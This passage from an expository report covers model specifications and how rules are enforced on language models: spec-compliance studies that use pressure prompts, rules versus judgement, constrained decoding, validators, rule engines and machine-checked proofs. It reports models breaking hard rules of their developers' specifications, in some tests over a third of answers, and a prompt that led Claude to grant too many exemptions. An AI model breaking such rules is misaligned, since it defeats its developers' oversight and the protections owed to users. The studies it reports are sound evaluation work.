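The explanations did better than the subrules here, clearly on Qwen2.5 and only slightly on Qwen3. This makes sense because a model that has learned a rule's purpose has evidence against readings that defeat that purpose. Still, the comparison covers only one kind of scenario and five rules. According to The Decoder, the study also found that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human, so the benefit of explaining a rule does not imply that a vague value can replace the rule.

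### How far models comply with published specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish specifications for their models, which lets outsiders test whether the models follow them. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted individual rules from the two documents and wrote four test prompts for each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the answers. The table covers only hard rules, which use words such as "must".

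| Model and its developer's document | Answers that broke a hard rule | Hard rules broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's Model Spec | 36.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's constitution | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's constitution | 0% | 0% |

The 70.7% figure is so high partly because a single bad answer out of four counts as breaking the rule. Much of the two Claude models' lead also comes from having an easier document, since they broke hard rules in about 19% of their answers on the Model Spec. GPT-4o is also 16 months older than the version of the Model Spec in the test. On a matched subset of the prompts, GPT-5.5, which is newer than that version, broke hard rules in 31.7% of its answers, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22–23% for the Claude models.

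The rates also depend on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer had other models judge a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Extracting the rules sometimes dropped their qualifications, which makes violations look more common. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Some failures come from the specifications themselves. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models from four companies over 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as fairness to poorer customers and business success. They then measured how much the answers differed. All five OpenAI models tested broke OpenAI's Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often on requests where the answers differed widely as on other requests.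 Many of these cases involved contradictions in the spec. For example, the instruction to assume that users mean well conflicts with safety limits when someone asks for risky information that might have a legitimate use.

The researchers also had three models judge whether answers complied with the document. The models' agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they disagreed mostly because they interpreted the principles differently. Fine-tuning cannot fix this kind of failure while the document supports two answers, because the examples or rewards will be inconsistent too.

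### The case for rules and the case for judgement

Developers have to decide how much of a specification should be firm rules and how much should explain values that the model applies with its own judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules and Claude's constitution more on judgement, but both contain some of each.

Rules are useful because people can read them, predict their effects and check whether the model follows them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework that people outside the company can understand and help shape. Rhodes and Singer's work illustrates why rules are easier to test. Their procedure discarded many passages of the two specifications, and a human expert who checked a small sample of the discarded passages disagreed with more than half of the rejections. Many such passages describe how the assistant behaves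 without stating a rule, so the model must follow them but they are harder to turn into a test. A detailed rule also leaves a model less room to reason its way to a harmful exception, and adding subrules reduced misuse in the midtraining experiment.

The case for relying on a model's judgement is that no list of rules covers every situation and that rules conflict, as Zhang and colleagues found in thousands of cases. A model that has learned why a rule exists may be able to work out what to do when no rule applies or two rules conflict. Anthropic's results support this, because training on advice about other people's dilemmas improved the model's conduct in its own. But judgement is harder to predict, and the model may weigh two values differently than its developer would.

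The experiments suggest that training on rules with explanations prevents serious misconduct in unfamiliar scenarios better than training on the rules alone. They provide less evidence about everyday requirements, such as giving every customer the same answer about refunds, where consistency matters more than insight. None of these studies measured whether models trained on explanations apply a simple rule more or less consistently than models trained on the rule alone.

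## Enforcing rules outside the model

Training and prompting change how likely a model is to follow a rule, but neither makes a violation impossible. Ordinary program code can prevent violations of some rules because its effect does not depend on what the model has learned. It can block tokens while the model is writing or reject finished output that fails a check.

### Constrained decoding step by step

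Constrained decoding inserts a program between the model's probabilities and the step that picks a token. The program contains a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Reber's diagrams were formal grammars for strings of letters, and programmers write similar ones for JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields. The cycle for each token is:

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
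2. The program works out which tokens could come next in some valid output, given the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The system picks a token from what remains and starts again.

For each token *s*, the new probability is

*P*′(*s*) = *P*(*s*) / *Z* if the grammar allows *s*, and 0 if it does not

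where *Z* is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose a form accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model gives "Well" a probability of 0.70, "yes" 0.24 and "no" 0.06. Then *Z* is 0.30, and after masking "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2.

In Rana's experiment, a mask that blocked every token sequence that spells the forbidden word would have stopped Qwen2.5 from using it. But masking can guarantee a required format, such as JSON, only if the model finishes its output. In *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), masking raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's share of readable JSON outputs from 82.4% to 93.8% on one task. The remaining outputs probably reached the length limit before the closing brace.

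### How masking changes what a model writes

The program checks whether a valid output is still possible after a token, but ignores how likely a valid output is. If a model can start with either token A or token B, and both can lead to a valid output, the program allows both, even if a valid output is much less likely after A.

| First token | Probability | Chance of then ending in a valid output | Valid outputs, out of all outputs | Share of valid outputs | Share after masking |
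|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10% | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| B | 0.4 | 90% | 36% | 86% | 40% |

If the model wrote freely and a program discarded the invalid outputs, 42% of the outputs would remain, and only one in seven of those would begin with A. Masking allows both tokens at the first step because either can lead to a valid output, so the system still picks A 60% of the time. It then forces the text after A into a form the model would rarely have chosen.

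The distortion comes from the rescaling. After masking, a complete valid output *y* has the probability

*P*′(*y*) = *P*(*y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

with one *Z* for each step. The product is 0.1 for outputs that begin with A, so masking makes them ten times as likely as before. For B it is 0.9, and masking makes those outputs only 1.1 times as likely.

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, illustrate the effect with a grammar that excludes the words a model prefers, such as "great" and "huge". The most likely remaining word is "real", which leads the model to write "real disaster". The grammar allows this phrase, but the correct one would have been "major success".

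Generating text freely until an output follows the rules would avoid the distortion. This takes 2.4 attempts on average in the example, but it could take thousands with a grammar that the model rarely satisfies by chance. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, removes some of the distortion but takes more computation.

### Whether constraints lower quality

Several studies in 2026 found that strict formats make models less accurate, but differed on the cause. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. Averaged over the reasoning tasks, the six open-weight models lost 3.9 percentage points when the prompt only asked for a format, and another 1.6 when masking enforced it. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for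 a format.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blamed masking instead. In one of their examples, a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON field containing the answer. With masking it returned 27, the value of 2*x* − 1. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft, it returned the correct answer, 14.

They also tested models of several sizes on 500 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

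| Model size in weights | No format requested | Format requested, any format accepted | Format requested, only the correct format accepted | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Reddy and colleagues compare the second and last columns of scores and find that masking lowers accuracy by 9 to 28 points across their six models. But the second column includes right answers that a program expecting JSON could not have read. If those count as wrong, as in the third column, masking barely lowers accuracy and sometimes raises it. The 7-billion-weight model often solved the problem but ignored the format. Masking corrected the format but seldom preserved the right answer.

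This probably also explains the disagreement with Lee and colleagues. Their open models were newer and may have followed the requested format more often, so masking would have changed less.

Nguyen and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the loss disappears when the prompt and expected format are the same with and without masking. They prove this for cases where the reasoning text is fixed and the grammar allows the right answer. Every *Z* is at most 1, so dividing by them can only raise the right answer's probability. Their experiments on open models support this, though they counted any answer in the wrong format as wrong. When Gemma 2 had to reason inside JSON, masking raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 0% to 86.7%.

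That jump comes mostly from formatting. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Isn't Usable* that the same model routinely wraps its JSON in extra formatting marks that a strict parser rejects, and that 88.4% of its answers were correct apart from those marks. A short program that strips the marks would recover most of these answers without masking.

The proof is also compatible with the distortion in the example of A and B. Suppose every valid output beginning with B is right and every other output is wrong. Masking raises the model's accuracy from 36% to 40%, but generating outputs until one is valid would raise it to 86%.

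The proof does not cover models that reason inside the required format, because the mask then alters the reasoning too. In that situation, the 14-billion-weight model tested by Reddy and colleagues scored 91.1% on school mathematics with a prompt alone and 86.4% with masking, even though only correctly formatted answers counted.

All three groups found that a similar remedy helped, letting the model reason freely and applying the format only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 3 for the last letter of each name in lists of four. The model scored 2.0% when masking applied throughout and the reasoning was inside JSON, and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and masking applied only to the final answer.

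A mask can also encode facts about the answer. For the names task, the grammar required an answer of exactly four letters. One model correctly listed the last letters of "Selina Tasha Jarrod Maddy" as a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday", which the mask changed to "aady". Such constraints added as much as 17.4 points. They require knowing something about the answer in advance, and this grammar would have accepted any four letters.

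Masking can also be slow. Galeone and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found that masked responses were 3.6 to 8.2 times slower than unconstrained ones. They also report poor accuracy, but they gave the masked models no instructions about the format. Lee and colleagues left this set-up out of their own tests because it produces incoherent text. The slowdown depends on the software, and other researchers are working on faster versions.

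Developers can also train the model to fit the grammar. Tuccio and colleagues had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights generate several outputs for each input under a grammar mask. A copy of the model without this training scored each output on how likely it was given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Training reinforced outputs that scored above the others in their group, without labelled answers.

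On three tasks, including translation into sign-language notation, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over masking alone, without extra computation when the model answers. Using either score alone could make the model worse, since the first favours generic text. The mask still guarantees valid output, while the new weights lead the model to choose valid tokens even without it.

### Validators and rule engines

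Masking suits rules that a program can check on unfinished text. A grammar can require an invoice to contain a total, but checking that the total equals the sum of the items is easier once the invoice is complete. A validator, a program that accepts or rejects finished output, can make that check. After a rejection, the system can have the model try again, refer the case to a person, or stop. The validator guarantees that output failing its checks doesn't get through, but not that the model will ever produce output that passes.

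A rule engine goes further and makes the decision, while the model only supplies the facts. In the legal questions, for example, a model extracted the facts and an engine applied the law to them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to build such systems and proposes one division of labour for all of them, in which the model handles perception, language and ambiguity, and the rules handle whatever people need to guarantee, audit or explain.

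In one example from Handschuh and colleagues, a model reads a contract and reports that the customer is Acme AG, quoting the words "Acme AG (the Customer)". A program checks that the quotation occurs word for word in the contract and that the name occurs in the quotation. A rule then decides whether the system accepts the finding as a fact. The system may store the model's stated confidence but does not use it to accept findings. It also distinguishes four outcomes: the call failed, the reply had the wrong format, the model found the text unclear, or the rules could not settle the question. Handschuh and colleagues also report cases in which a model alone did as well as or better than a model combined with rules, so a designer should first check whether the rules are needed.

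A September 2026 study of medical billing had equally mixed results. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) invented a fee catalogue in the style of the German one and wrote 36 cases in which a doctor claims payment for two or three services. Program code handled everything that depended only on structured data, such as whether a claim exceeded the maximum quantity or combined services that can't be billed together. For instance, the limit for one kind of blood sampling rose from two to three at the start of 2025, and the code applied the limit in force on the treatment date.

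For each service, a model then judged whether the doctor's notes supported the claim, contradicted it or lacked required information. If a judgement of support or contradiction came without a word-for-word quotation from the notes, the program discarded it and marked the case as impossible to evaluate, unless something else already required a rejection. In the comparison condition, the model received the whole catalogue and the case in one prompt and made every decision itself.

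| Model | Right outcomes out of 36, with rules in code | Right outcomes, model alone | Wrongly approved, with rules in code | Wrongly approved, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The explicit procedure helped two models and hurt two. Each model was run only once on 36 cases, so the larger Qwen3's one-case difference is not meaningful, but Gemma's loss of seven cases and MedGemma's nine fewer wrong approvals are harder to dismiss as chance. The quotation check may explain part of the losses, because it discarded some correct judgements that lacked a valid quotation. The system also approves a case only if the model judges every service as supported, so errors accumulate across services, as they do across long lists of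 instructions.

Hölter and colleagues also tested the models without the catalogue's list of what the notes must contain. All four became worse at spotting missing information, and MedGemma, which had caught 5 of 14 such items with the list, caught none. But Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 got more cases right overall without it. The list seems to have improved one kind of judgement while making others worse, a side effect that the part of the procedure run as code did not have. The elaborate legal prompt that made Claude grant too many exemptions seems to have had a similar effect.

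### Machine-checked proof

The strictest validators are proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, in which a user writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of how the proof was found. A language model can therefore make any number of wrong attempts, which take time but will not make the kernel accept a false statement.

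Checking proofs with a kernel lets people trust work that nobody could read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kernels can have bugs, so Anthropic also checked the proof with a second, independent kernel. Lean's developers (2026) point out that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

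Formal verification applies the same method to software. A specification states what a program must do, and a proof shows that the program does it on every input the specification covers. This used to be too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the first machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, from 2005, at about 60,000 lines.

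In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The researchers automatically derived the formal specifications from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Claude then had to prove that no input below 64 MB could make the test program crash.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news item, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq. A test program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Some proofs could not succeed at first because the software was faulty. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and it prepared fixes. One bug let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat,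 a library for reading XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries. The proofs establish that the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, whereas most servers and personal computers use other processors, for which the compiled code is different. A library could also pass many such tests without working correctly, for example by reading every file as empty.

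### From the world to the formal input

A proof can cover more than crashes if someone writes a richer specification. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, matches the format's published standard. But that standard is written in English, so a proof assistant cannot check whether the formal version means the same thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the machine and the assumptions. They consider combining AI with formal methods an excellent way to find bugs, but think that having the model do everything does not yet settle whether the code is correct.

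Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems with the label can still have bugs. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, discusses a specification language that can express properties such as "at most one traffic light is ever green" or "this light eventually turns yellow", but points out that people must state a property before they can verify it. Many requirements in developers' specifications for their models, such as giving honest and helpful advice, have no formal statement that a checker could use.

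The same gap exists in simpler systems. A grammar can ensure that a date has a day, a month and a year, but not that the date is Adam Kalai's birthday. A rule engine applies the spacecraft law correctly to the facts it receives, so if a model misreads a pilot's 980 flight hours as 1,080, the engine will wrongly grant the exemption even though every step of its derivation is valid.

This matters more when the translation happens often. A software specification needs translating once, and the proof then covers every input in its range. People can read the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines and compare it with the accepted one, without reading the 13 million lines below it. A billing system relies on the model's learned reading to translate new notes for every patient, and nobody checks most of the results by hand. Requiring the model to quote the file catches flight hours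 that appear nowhere in it, but not hours that belong to another pilot listed on the same page.
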